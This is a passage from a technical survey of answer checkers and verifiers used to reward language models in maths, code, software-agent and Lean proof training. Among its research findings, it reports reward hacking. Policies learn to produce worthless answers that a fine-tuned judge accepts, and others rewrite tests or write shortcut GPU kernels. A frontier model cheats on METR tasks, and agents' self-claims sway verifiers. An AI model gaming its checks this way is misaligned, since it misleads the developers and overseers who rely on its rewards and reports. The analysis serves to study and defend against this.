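The two settings of Math-Verify, a widely used checker from Hugging Face, disagreed on 49.9% of the full set of rewrites. That set includes forms that the plain-expression setting isn't meant for. So two teams could both report using Math-Verify and still give the same solution opposite labels.

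The text normaliser's score is high partly because Xin left out rewrites that involve sets or unreduced fractions, which the normaliser is not claimed to handle. It rejected all 2,696 of them, and counting them would lower its score to about 87%. Math-Verify's default setting accepted every unreduced fraction.

Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default setting's false negatives. Both Math-Verify settings rejected ½ when it was followed by a full stop. The three-stage checker never rejected a rewrite it could read, but it crashed or returned no verdict on the other 12.7%.

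That checker also produced false positives. It treats an answer a as numerically equal to the reference r if the difference is within a ten-thousandth of r:

|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|

The checker's tolerance makes sense for rounded decimals but is wrong for counting problems. For a reference answer of 10,000, the permitted difference is 1, so the checker accepts 10,001. Xin tested answers that were off by one, and the checker accepted all of them when the reference was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller. The other three setups rejected every off-by-one answer.

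The percentages show that a solution's label can depend on settings that papers rarely report. They aren't error rates for training, because real models don't produce these rewrites in equal proportions, and Xin did not train any models.

### Correct answers that rules reject

To measure errors on real model outputs, Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 responses to problems from four maths datasets used for reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o decide whether each answer matched the reference. On a sample of 1,000 responses, including some to science questions, GPT-4o's decisions agreed closely with those of two human annotators (F1 of 0.98).

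They then tested three rule-based checkers on the responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. On maths, all three checkers had a precision of at least 0.99.

| Checker | Average recall, four maths datasets | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.86 | 0.35 |
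| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Verl, which mostly compares text, had the lowest recall. On the general-science dataset, which also covers subjects such as finance, the checkers missed between 42% and 65% of correct answers. Recall was also lower for responses from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the problems that only those models can solve, which tend to have more complicated answers.

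A much-quoted figure from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the problem seem worse. The researchers sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 maths problems and checked them with the rule-based Prime Verifier. It rejected 226,000 responses that had an answer in the required box. Two language models then rechecked these, and both marked 87,000 of them (38.5%) as correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with only one.

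The paper's abstract describes this as over 38% of model-generated responses, but 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that were correct. There were more than a million responses in total, so the false negatives make up less than 9% of them. If the checker correctly accepted nearly all the others, its recall was about 0.90, in line with the maths figures in the table.

Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause of mismatches was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. For one problem, the reference was "any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting was the second most common cause, and differences in notation, such as writing an interval as an inequality, were the third. Spaces and punctuation were the main cause in Xin's results, but she chose which rewrites to test, while Xu and colleagues counted mismatches in answers a model wrote.

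False negatives waste training data. In a reinforcement-learning run on difficult problems, the Prime Verifier marked no solution correct for about half the problems early in training. When language models rechecked the solutions, that share fell to 35%. The policy therefore learned nothing from another 15% of the problems, even though it had solved each of them at least once.

Rejecting only some of the correct solutions to a problem instead trains the model against the rejected ones. Suppose four of eight solutions are correct and the checker rejects one of them because of its notation. The average reward is 0.375. Subtracting it from each reward gives the three accepted solutions a score of 0.625 and the rejected one −0.375, the same as the wrong ones. The update therefore makes that valid notation less likely.

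### Handing the comparison to a model

An answer-matching model can learn equivalences that nobody has written down as rules. To train and test the xVerify models, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected responses by 19 language models to questions from 24 benchmarks, including multiple-choice, short-answer, classification and maths questions. GPT-4o labelled every response twice. People labelled all the test examples, the harder maths problems in the training set, and the cases where GPT-4o's two labels disagreed. The researchers also generated equivalent forms of many answers to make the training data more varied. All the xVerify models, the smallest of which has half a billion parameters, scored above 95% in accuracy and F1, even on benchmarks absent from training.

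A rule-based checker is nearly always right when it accepts an answer, so there is little point in rechecking those answers with a model. Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid in which Math-Verify checks every answer first and a model rechecks only the rejected ones. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had not been trained as a verifier, recall on DeepScaleR, one of the four maths datasets, rose from 0.935 to 0.968, while precision fell from 0.995 to 0.986.

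They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on DeepScaleR. Its best average score on six maths benchmarks was 55.0 with Math-Verify alone and 57.3 with the hybrid. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer, but the gap remained when they trained for longer with Math-Verify alone. On general science, where Math-Verify missed over half the correct answers, a hybrid with a different answer-matching model raised the score on a graduate-level exam from 41.4 to 45.0.

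TinyV is a hybrid that needs less compute. It has 1.5 billion parameters, answers "True" or "False" without writing any reasoning, and adds 6% to training time. For two 7-billion-parameter policies, average scores rose by 2.6 and 2.8 points over the Prime Verifier alone. For the first policy, nearly all the gain came from one of the four benchmarks, a set of problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to match. Its score there rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while the other three scores changed by about a point or less. However, they scored those three benchmarks with the Prime Verifier, which may have rejected some of the answers that the policy learned to write when trained with TinyV.

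### A reward that parted from the truth

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model in their hybrid, expecting better results. They had it write judgements of sample answers, kept those whose verdict agreed with GPT-4o's, and trained it on about 20,000 of them. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the model's average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

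The researchers used this model in the hybrid to train a new policy. At each checkpoint they also had GPT-4o judge the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems, and they call its verdict the oracle reward. The training reward stayed close to the oracle reward for about 450 iterations, then surged while the oracle reward fell steeply, because the policy had learned to write worthless answers that the fine-tuned model accepted. The policy's benchmark scores dropped, and training eventually collapsed. Even the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6, little better than with rules alone.

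The same thing happened in two more runs. On Skywork-OR1, a harder maths dataset, the rewards diverged after about 400 steps, and the policy's best score was 55.5, compared with 58.7 with rules alone. On general science, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy finished at 35.9, slightly below its score of 36.4 before training.

GPT-4o is also an answer-matching model, and humans checked its accuracy only on ordinary responses, not on ones written to exploit a judge. The oracle reward could therefore have been too high as well. But benchmark scores also fell, which is separate evidence that the policy was getting worse.

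No such gap appeared with the original model, before fine-tuning, but it often accepted worthless answers when Huang and colleagues tested it on them directly. They suspect that their policy was too weak to discover that such answers would be accepted. Other answer-matching models can also accept near-empty responses, and Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy collapsed into producing them.

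### Why discriminative models held up better

Generative answer-matching models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while discriminative ones, such as xVerify, give the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues tested both types with 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. The table gives the highest acceptance rate for any of six representative kinds, and the accuracy on ordinary answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

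| Model | Reasons in writing | Precision | Recall | Worst acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B reasoning model, original | yes | 0.68 | 0.49 | 25.5% |
| Same model, fine-tuned | yes | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | yes | 0.90 | 0.86 | 28.5% |
| xVerify, 0.5B | no | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.4% |
| xVerify, 3B | no | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.1% |

A verifier can be accurate on ordinary answers and still accept worthless ones. General-Verifier had the highest recall on ordinary answers but accepted over a quarter of one kind of worthless answer. Large models weren't always resistant either. A 72-billion-parameter model specialised in maths accepted 12.0% of the worthless answers on average, compared with 1.2% for a general model of the same size.

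The researchers offer two explanations for xVerify's resistance. They suggest that a misleading answer can steer the text a generative model writes before its verdict towards approval, whereas a discriminative model has no intermediate reasoning to steer. They also suggest that training a model only to tell correct answers from incorrect ones teaches it to ignore irrelevant features of the text. A generative model learns to produce whole passages, so it may pick up accidental links between style and verdict.

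Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate either one. The two discriminative models in the table come from one project, and its larger, more varied and partly human-labelled training data might explain their resistance just as well. A fairer test would train the same model on the same examples, once with written reasoning and once without.

Huang and colleagues confirmed the result in training. With the larger xVerify model in the hybrid, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout. The policy scored 21.7 on AIME 2024 near the end of the run, compared with 20.4 for the original hybrid's best checkpoint. They recommend rules where precision and recall are both high, and a hybrid with a discriminative model elsewhere.

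Written reasoning did help GenRM, but recognising that two short expressions are equal often takes far less reasoning than checking a whole solution.

### Hardening a model against known failures

Another defence is to fine-tune the answer-matching model on responses that have fooled it, labelled correctly. Gupta and Joshi report that this hardening cut the mean number of false positives over ten training runs from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the improvement in the mean. Across two datasets, hardening also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused without it.

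The protection is incomplete, since a new search still found responses that the hardened models accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The experiment also used only one pairing of policy and judge. A second method, training the model to reject truncated responses, reduced the false-positive rate on known attacks to 0.1%, but its developers tested it only on fixed examples, not against a policy that adapts to it.

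### Why better matching added so little

Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed test set, but using it as the reward improved a policy by only 0.8 points.

One likely reason is that the two usually agree. If Math-Verify already accepts 93% of correct maths answers, a perfect matcher would change the reward for only the other 7%. The policy can also adapt to the rules. Gupta and Joshi note that policies have learned to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for. This removes some false negatives without changing the checker. The test set for xVerify, by contrast, contains answers by many models to several styles of prompt, including some that left the answer's format open. A model that can handle this variety has less of an advantage once a policy has settled into one format.

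A fixed test set also contains no responses written to exploit the model being tested, so a model can score well on it and still make an error that a policy will later learn to trigger. The fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model had this problem. Accuracy still matters up to a point. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that answer-matching models with accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than when it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. But experiments with planted errors show that whether an error is random or exploitable matters more than how often it occurs.

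### Answers that are mathematical objects

Developers often avoid problems when rules can't match their answers to a key. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) argue that this has left language models with too little training in deriving complicated expressions. The team, mainly at Meta, built Principia, a collection of benchmarks and 248,000 training problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions.

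Math-Verify was compared with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on answers of this kind. People examined 168 cases where the two disagreed and found that o3 was right in 158 of them (94.05%). This is strong evidence that o3 matches such answers better, but checking only disagreements can't reveal errors that both make. The answers were also ordinary ones, so the comparison doesn't show how o3 would behave if its judgments were used as the reward for training a policy.

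For training, Aggarwal and colleagues used a different answer-matching model, GPT-OSS-120B. They found that a strong model was crucial for training on this data. Four policies trained this way scored 7.2 to 18.4 points higher on the Principia benchmark than the models they started from. They also improved on AIME 2024, where the answers are whole numbers, and on multiple-choice science questions, so training on answers that are hard to check seems to help with easier formats too.

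An experiment in *TinyV* supports the same conclusion. A policy trained on problems with easily matched answers scored 53.0% on the hard-to-match benchmark, while one trained with the same rule-based checker on problems prone to false negatives scored 58.6%. The two training sets differ in other respects, so answer format may not be the only cause. Still, leaving out every problem that a rule can't check evidently has a drawback, even if it makes the labels cleaner.

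### What a verifier learns from these labels

The same errors affect a verifier trained on a checker's labels. Rules rarely accept a wrong answer, so the "correct" labels are reliable apart from solutions that were right by luck. Most of the errors are among the "incorrect" labels. If a share s of the solutions is correct, R is the checker's recall, and false positives are rare enough to ignore, the share of "incorrect" labels that are wrong is

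s(1 − R) / [s(1 − R) + (1 − s)]

If a checker has a recall of 0.9 and rejects every incorrect solution, about 9% of the solutions it rejects are actually correct when half of all solutions are correct, and 47% when nine in ten are. Its "incorrect" labels therefore become less reliable as the model writing the solutions improves, even if recall stays the same. In practice, recall also tends to fall, which makes these labels even less reliable.

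These errors depend on how the answer is written, so the verifier can't average them out as it could random errors. If a checker always rejects angles in degrees, the verifier may learn to do the same, and it would then pass over correct solutions that use degrees in best-of-N selection.

The filter used for Heimdall, which removes problems whose sampled solutions are all correct or all wrong, could concentrate these errors. Suppose all 16 solutions to a problem are correct, but 15 give the answer as π/4 and one as 45°. The filter would remove this problem if the labels were accurate, but it keeps the problem because the checker marks one solution wrong for its notation alone. Whole-number answers, as in AIME, largely avoid this, but requiring them narrows the range of training problems.

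A hybrid would correct many of these labels. If developers use it only once, to label a fixed set of ordinary solutions, no policy can learn to exploit it, and its occasional false positives should do limited damage. Co-training is riskier because, if an answer-matching model replaced the rules in PRIME or *RL Tango*, the policy could learn to trigger the model's errors, and the verifier would learn those errors when retrained.

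## Unit tests as labels for models that judge code

Two correct programs can look different, so a checker runs code against tests instead of comparing it with a stored solution. Developers turn the results into training data much as they do in maths. They label a program "correct" if it passes every test, and train the judging model on these labels without ever giving it the tests.

Gupta and Joshi point out that tests, unlike answer-matching rules, mostly err by accepting incorrect programs. For code, "correct" labels therefore deserve more suspicion than "incorrect" ones.

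### Following a false label

Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Leap years are divisible by 4, but years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The tests use the years 2023, 2024 and 2000. In the programs below, `%` gives the remainder after division.

| Program | Tests passed | Label | Result for 1900 (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: `year % 4 == 0` | 3 of 3 | correct | wrong |
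| B: `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` | 2 of 3 (fails on 2000) | incorrect | right |
| C: `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)` | 3 of 3 | correct | right |

Program A ignores the rule about centuries but passes because 2000 is a leap year anyway. It gets three years in every 400 wrong, while B gets only one wrong, so the tests give the better label to the worse program.

If a developer trains a judge on these labels to assess one program at a time, rejecting A because it will fail on 1900 counts as a mistake, while overlooking century years and accepting A earns the full reward. If the judge compares programs in pairs, it is rewarded for preferring A to B but not for preferring C to A. Many sampled programs will probably share A's mistake, and each adds another false label, though a fourth test, on 1900, would correct them all.

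### JURIST: choosing the program that passes

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JURIST*, trained a judge with 1.7 billion parameters to choose among programs written for contest problems. Like the model in *V1*, it compares programs in pairs. It reads the problem and two candidates, writes out its reasoning and picks the one it judges better. With four candidates, it compares all six pairs, and the program with the most wins becomes the final answer.

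During training, the judge earns a reward of 1 for choosing a program that passes the tests, 0.5 for choosing one that fails, and 0 for a response in the wrong format. GRPO scores each judgement relative to others on the same problem, so a wrong choice can score below zero despite its reward of 0.5. For example, if four judgements earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.625, so before rescaling the two right choices score 0.375, the wrong choice −0.125 and the wrongly formatted response −0.625. Once the judge always follows the format, the rescaling makes rewards of 1 and 0.5 equivalent to 1 and 0.

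Most of the easily obtained training data differed from the programs the judge would evaluate in use. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new contest problems and records their release dates. Qin and colleagues trained on problems from before August 2024, with programs by two relatively weak models. They tested on 131 problems released between February and May 2025, which were harder and usually came with programs by a stronger model. They also had a small "meta set" of problems from the six months before the test period, with programs by two strong models.

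The meta set was too small to train a good judge by itself, so the researchers used it to decide how much the older data should count. Each training sample i has a weight αᵢ, which changes during training in proportion to

gᵢ · g(meta)

where gᵢ is the gradient of the judge's loss on that sample and g(meta) is the gradient of its loss on the meta set. (This leaves out the optimizer's own scaling.) The product is positive if learning from the sample also reduces the loss on the meta set. For example, if g(meta) is (1, 1), a sample with gradient (2, 1) gives 3 and gains weight, while one with gradient (1, −2) gives −1 and loses weight.

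Samples that the judge has already mastered barely change in weight. If the judge chooses correctly with probability p, the change in weight is scaled by √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 1. The version that worked best with reinforcement learning had only six weights, each shared by all samples from one of two contest websites at one of three levels of difficulty.

The table shows the percentage of test problems for which the chosen program passed every test. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale wrote four candidates for each problem. The figures are averages over five evaluation runs for the untrained judge and ten for the trained judges.

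| Method of choosing | All problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 76.0 | 54.9 |
| Untrained judge | 79.9 | 62.0 |
| Trained on older data, equal weights | 83.4 | 69.0 |
| Trained on older data and meta set together | 82.8 | 67.7 |
| JURIST (learned weights) | 84.7 | 71.6 |
| Perfect judge | 87.0 | 75.4 |

Training on the test labels accounts for about 3.5 of the 4.9 points of improvement over the untrained judge, and the learned weights added about 1.4. Qin and colleagues found this second gain statistically significant, but their ten runs repeated only the judging and reused the same trained models, so the gain might be smaller or larger if they trained the judges again.

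The choice of program mattered on only about 31 problems, because all four candidates passed on 63.4% of the full set and none passed on 13%. In a single run, JURIST chose a passing program on 90.2% of those problems, compared with 83.8% for DeepSeek GRM, a judge about nine times its size. The difference is two problems. JURIST also matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard problems in that run, at 73.8%, although JURIST's ten-run average is lower. The difference in cost is much clearer, since one pass through the test set cost $0.23 with JURIST and $106.48 with Claude.

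Qin and colleagues also tested JURIST on programs by three other models, and it outperformed DeepSeek GRM each time. But all four models had supplied programs for either the training set or the meta set, so the experiment doesn't show how JURIST would handle an unfamiliar model's code. The scoring also depends on the benchmark's tests. If the judge had learned to approve programs like A in the leap-year example, and the benchmark's tests had the same gap, approving them would not lower the judge's score.

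### Judging a software agent's whole attempt

A software-engineering agent receives a bug report and a repository of code. It searches the files, runs commands and edits the code, then submits its changes as a patch. Its trajectory is the full record of what it wrote, did and saw. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real GitHub issues, each with hidden tests. For training, developers use similar issues and label each trajectory by whether its patch passes tests that failed before the bug was fixed.

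*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes an early verifier of this kind, which learned to predict "yes" or "no" for each of 1,318 successful and 1,318 unsuccessful trajectories. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, used the same approach on a larger scale. They found that verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories could choose worse patches as the number of candidates grew, much as the grade-school verifier did beyond 400 candidates. With more than 20,000 training trajectories, extra candidates generally helped.

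Trajectory length was another obstacle. Earlier verifiers could process at most about 32,000 tokens, but only 12.5% of the trajectories in one of Shum and colleagues' tests fit within that limit. Their model can process up to 256,000 tokens. When it chose among 32 attempts at each issue, the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved rose from 51.6% to 62.0% for one agent and from 67.0% to 74.6% for a stronger one.

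For a new bug, the hidden tests don't exist yet, so the practical alternative to a verifier is to have a model write tests. The best test-writing method that Shum and colleagues tried reached 54.6% and 67.6% for the same two agents. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, found the two approaches about equal and combined them. Their agent resolved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified issues in one attempt. When it made 26 attempts per issue, choosing among them with model-written tests and the project's existing tests raised this to 43.7%. Choosing with a trained verifier gave 42.8%, and combining the two methods gave 51.0%. Choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have given 64.4%.

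The combined method first keeps the patches that the verifier scores highest. It then ranks them by adding the number of new tests each patch passes to its verifier score. Because the verifier score lies between 0 and 1, it serves only to break ties between patches that pass the same number of tests. For example, a patch that passes eight tests and scores 0.7 gets 8.7, which beats both a patch with eight tests and a score of 0.4 (8.4) and one with seven tests and a score of 0.95 (7.95).

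Ties are common because model-written tests often give correct and incorrect patches the same result. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones. Occasionally a test accepted an incorrect patch and rejected a correct one.

The verifier had a different weakness, in that it seemed to give weight to the agent's claims about its own work. In one failed attempt that it approved, it paid most attention to passages where the agent claimed to have fixed the bug and handled the edge cases. Jain and colleagues conclude that such verifiers rely heavily on the agent's stated thoughts, but their measurements support a weaker claim. Removing the thoughts from the verifier's input lowered its result only from 42.8% to 41.4%, while removing everything except the patch lowered it to 37.6%. Most of that larger drop came from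 removing the commands and their output, which can be real evidence that a patch works. Still, a verifier that gives any weight to an agent's claims could reward an agent for making them.

### Adding a verifier to tests during training

When tests are available, they can only pass or fail a patch, so two failed patches earn the same reward even if one was nearly right. Shum and colleagues added the verifier's score s, between 0 and 1, to a reward from the tests:

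- 1 + s if the patch passes;
- s if the agent finishes but the patch fails;
- −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish.

A passing patch thus always receives at least as high a reward as a failing one. The verifier mainly helps when all attempts at an issue have the same test result, because the tests alone would then give the policy nothing to learn from. An agent trained with this reward resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified issues in one attempt, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. An agent trained on the verifier's scores alone improved quickly at first but did less well later, which the researchers attribute to errors in those scores.

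Here too, a verifier that selected well didn't always work well as a reward. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that improved best-of-N selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. In reinforcement learning, using the first as the reward led to steady improvement, while using the second made training collapse. The second was worse overall at separating successful from unsuccessful trajectories, and its scores matched the actual chance of success much less closely.

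Suppose, for example, that four of eight patches are correct. The verifier scores one correct patch 0.95, the other three 0.3, and each wrong patch 0.6. Best-of-N picks the patch at 0.95 and succeeds. In training, however, the update reinforces all four wrong patches, because they score above the average of about 0.53, and discourages three of the correct ones.

More recent results with stronger agents show smaller gains. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a general-purpose model chose among three agents' patches for each issue and resolved 78.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues. The best of the three agents resolved 76.8% alone, and always choosing correctly would have resolved 84.4%. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) checks an agent's individual actions as it works, and raised one agent's result from 75.5% to about 76.9%. An untrained version of the same small verifier did equally well, so training only lowered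 the cost slightly. Neither result is directly comparable with Shum and colleagues' gains, which came from choosing among 32 complete attempts.

A model that judges code only by reading it can approve programs that cannot run. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) examined answers from a damaged model that often wrote an extra closing bracket, which left about two-thirds of its programs invalid as Python. A 72-billion-parameter judge approved 60.6% of the invalid programs, though none could run and so none could pass a test. The judge had only a prompt and no training on test results, so a trained judge might do better, but a syntax check catches this fault with almost no computation.

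### How often the tests are wrong

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems from 2021. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding its tests 80-fold lowered models' measured success rates by up to 19.3–28.9%, and that 11% of its reference solutions contained errors.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 extra tests per task. Of the sampled programs that passed the original tests, 15.30% failed the extra ones. The original tests may have missed errors in these programs, but the extra tests can also be wrong.

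Zhang therefore examined all 2,821 programs of this kind that had earned a reward in a training experiment, and sorted them by cause using written rules that a person had approved. Only 47.57% were definitely wrong (uncertainty interval 36.4% to 60.5%). In the other cases, the extra tests had rejected correct code, used inputs that the task didn't allow, enforced a convention that the task hadn't stated, or hit a time or memory limit. The estimate started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests. Averaging by task instead of by program gives 81%, so a few tasks must account for many of the disputed programs.

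Longer test suites can replace false positives with false negatives. MBPP also produces false negatives because its problem statements don't give the function names that the tests expect. Fetanat found that supplying the names raised a model's chance of at least one success in 128 attempts from 12.45% to 79.38%. A judge trained on the original results would have learned to reject many correct programs because of their function names.

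Tests for software agents have both kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 audit in which an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be incorrect but still passed. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, and for 18.4% on the first try. For the R2E-Gym tasks that Jain and colleagues built, the figure was at least 25.0%. These percentages count tasks with an exploitable gap. They are not false-positive rates for the patches agents normally submit, since most agents aren't searching for gaps. Repairing the tests was also difficult. When a language model wrote new tests to close the gaps, 61.9% were defective and rejected the project's own correct patch.

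OpenAI's 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro also found tests that reject correct code. According to Shum and colleagues, this happens with tests from real projects because they are often too specific and some are unrelated to the issue. If a bug report calls for an error message but the hidden test requires the project developers' exact wording, a correct patch that words the message differently will fail.

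A program can also give the right output on every input and still not do what the task requires. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write GPU kernels, which are short programs for graphics processors, unrelated to Lean's kernel. The aim is a fast new implementation in the Triton language, but a model can pass the tests by adding a dummy kernel that only copies data and calling the standard PyTorch library for the calculation. More test inputs wouldn't expose this, since the library's answers are correct.

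Woo and colleagues added a rule-based check for such shortcuts and a language model that judges whether the kernel does the required work. The table shows the percentage of tasks with at least one accepted solution in ten attempts. AutoTriton is an earlier model, trained by reinforcement learning.

| Model and tasks | Without the added checks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton, single operations | 87% | 57% |
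| AutoTriton, combined operations | 94% | 1% |
| TritonRL, single operations | 81% | 78% |
| TritonRL, combined operations | 77% | 23% |

TritonRL's score on single operations barely changed under the added checks, which Woo and colleagues take as evidence that the model learned to write real kernels. But on combined operations, most of its apparent successes also disappeared, even though its training reward had included those checks. The untrained base model's score on these tasks fell from 56% to zero, so reinforcement learning didn't create the shortcut. The stricter labels also depend partly on a language model's judgment, which a policy might learn to influence.

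### Leaky tests compared with tests that a policy can alter

Zhang's preregistered main experiment measured how much the errors in MBPP's tests harm a policy. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, five times with rewards from the original tests and five times with rewards from the extra ones, keeping everything else the same.

The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but this made almost no difference to what the models learned. On new tasks scored with the extra tests, the version trained on those tests was only 0.20 points ahead. The upper confidence limit was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. False positives were not rewarded more often as training went on, even in a follow-up that ran twice as long.

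One reason is that the original tests usually give wrong programs that pass the same reward as right ones. If three programs for a task pass and one is a false positive, all three get the same score, so the update doesn't favour the wrong one. It favours wrong programs over right ones only when every passing program is a false positive, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program. The model also made most of the recurring mistakes before training, which suggests that training selected existing errors rather than teaching new ones.

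Before training, Zhang could predict which tasks would produce false positives by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both sets of tests. Tasks with more false positives in this sample tended to have more during training (rank correlation 0.80). On tasks that Zhang flagged from the sample, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. A developer could use the same method to find doubtful labels before training a judge.

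The result is reassuring about policies, but only for small models and short training runs. It is weak evidence about judges, and Zhang did not train one on these labels. A policy can write correct programs despite an occasional reward for a wrong one, but a judge has to tell correct programs from wrong ones, and each false label trains it to treat a wrong program as correct.

Outcomes were much worse in other experiments, where Gupta and Joshi report that policies able to alter the tests sometimes learned to exploit them heavily. The difference is probably because the gaps in MBPP's tests vary from task to task. A mistake that passes the tests for a leap-year function won't help with sorting a list, but a policy that learns to rewrite its tests can do so on every task.

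Frontier models also exploit the checks in their tasks. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. The model cheated often enough for the scoring choice to change the estimate more than 20-fold.

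## Lean as a source of labels for proofs in ordinary language

Lean's kernel has none of the gaps that let wrong programs pass unit tests, but it can't check a proof written in ordinary language. To label such a proof, developers have to connect it to formal code, and most label errors come from that step.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Because the kernel doesn't check what a statement was meant to say, a slip in formalising it can make a theorem trivially true. Suppose someone wants to formalise the claim that every number below zero is smaller than its square, and writes:

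`theorem below_zero (x : ℕ) (h : x < 0) : x < x ^ 2`

Here ℕ means the natural numbers, which start at 0 in Lean, so no x satisfies x < 0. The theorem is true only because it applies to no numbers. The kernel would also accept a proof that every natural number below zero equals 5. Replacing ℕ with ℤ, the integers, gives the intended claim.

CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, once had a similar fault. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a problem whose formal version should have required a period N to be the smallest possible. Instead, the formal conditions contradicted each other, so a prover could derive any conclusion from them.

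Other mistakes make a statement false. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0 and dividing by zero also gives 0, so an equation that holds on paper may fail in Lean. Sometimes the error is in the original problem. One problem in ProverBench, another benchmark, swaps two variables in the general solution of an equation, so even a faithful translation into Lean is false. If developers used a false statement to label proofs, Lean would reject every attempt, including sound proofs of the intended theorem.

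The same paper reports an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks. Automatic checks on 13 versions of these benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total, produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 included a mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the hypotheses. Neither number gives an error rate, because many findings are only warnings and the same problem can appear in several versions. Such checks also can't detect when a consistent, provable statement differs from what its author meant.

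A good prover can expose some of these faults. *MechGeo* (2026), a system for olympiad geometry, proved 12 of 14 statements from an existing benchmark. For the other two, it constructed Lean-verified counterexamples showing that the statements lacked necessary assumptions. After experts repaired them, the system proved both. This method finds false statements but misses ones that are too weak, because those are easier to prove.

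The software around the kernel can fail as well. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let the command `apply?` report success without the usual kernel check. At least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs depended on this bug. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* warns that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any such loophole that raises their reward.

### Writing the prose and the formal proof together

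One way to label a proof is to translate it into Lean, but the translator may fill gaps that the author left. If the translator repairs a flawed argument, Lean will accept the repaired version, and the flawed original will be labelled "correct". *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translation, and says the system must avoid this kind of silent repair.

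Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, had a model write the prose and the formal proof together. They started from about 17,800 theorem statements that already existed in Lean, mostly competition-style algebra, inequalities and number theory. For each one, a Claude model wrote a numbered proof in a single response, giving every step both as a sentence and as Lean code. In a proof that 2t ≤ 1 + t² for every real number t, the first sentence observes that (t − 1)² can't be negative, and the code beside it is:

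`have h1 : (t - 1) ^ 2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg (t - 1)`

The researchers wanted to keep genuine mistakes as training examples, so they never showed the model Lean's response to its code. With that feedback, the model could have repaired its mistakes or given up. The researchers also never asked it to make errors on purpose.

Lean then checks the code. If all the code compiles and a second model call confirms that the prose matches it, every step is labeled "correct". Otherwise, only the steps before the first failure are labeled "correct", and the rest are labeled "incorrect".

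Code can fail because of a missing bracket even when the mathematics is sound. The second model call is therefore also given Lean's error message, and it classifies the fault as mathematical or only syntactic. It may try once to repair a syntax error without changing the mathematics, and the researchers keep the repair only if the code then compiles. The model call sorts the other failures into ten classes, six for mathematical faults, such as an unjustified assumption or a missing case, and four for failures of the formal code, such as citing a library theorem in the wrong form.

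Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed all proofs whose first failure belonged to one of the four code classes. This left 10,634 proofs (6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect) with 152,005 step labels, all produced without human annotation.

### A reward for finding the faulty step

The verifier trained on this data sees only the theorem and the prose. It writes out its reasoning, labels every step and gives a verdict on the whole proof. Its reward is

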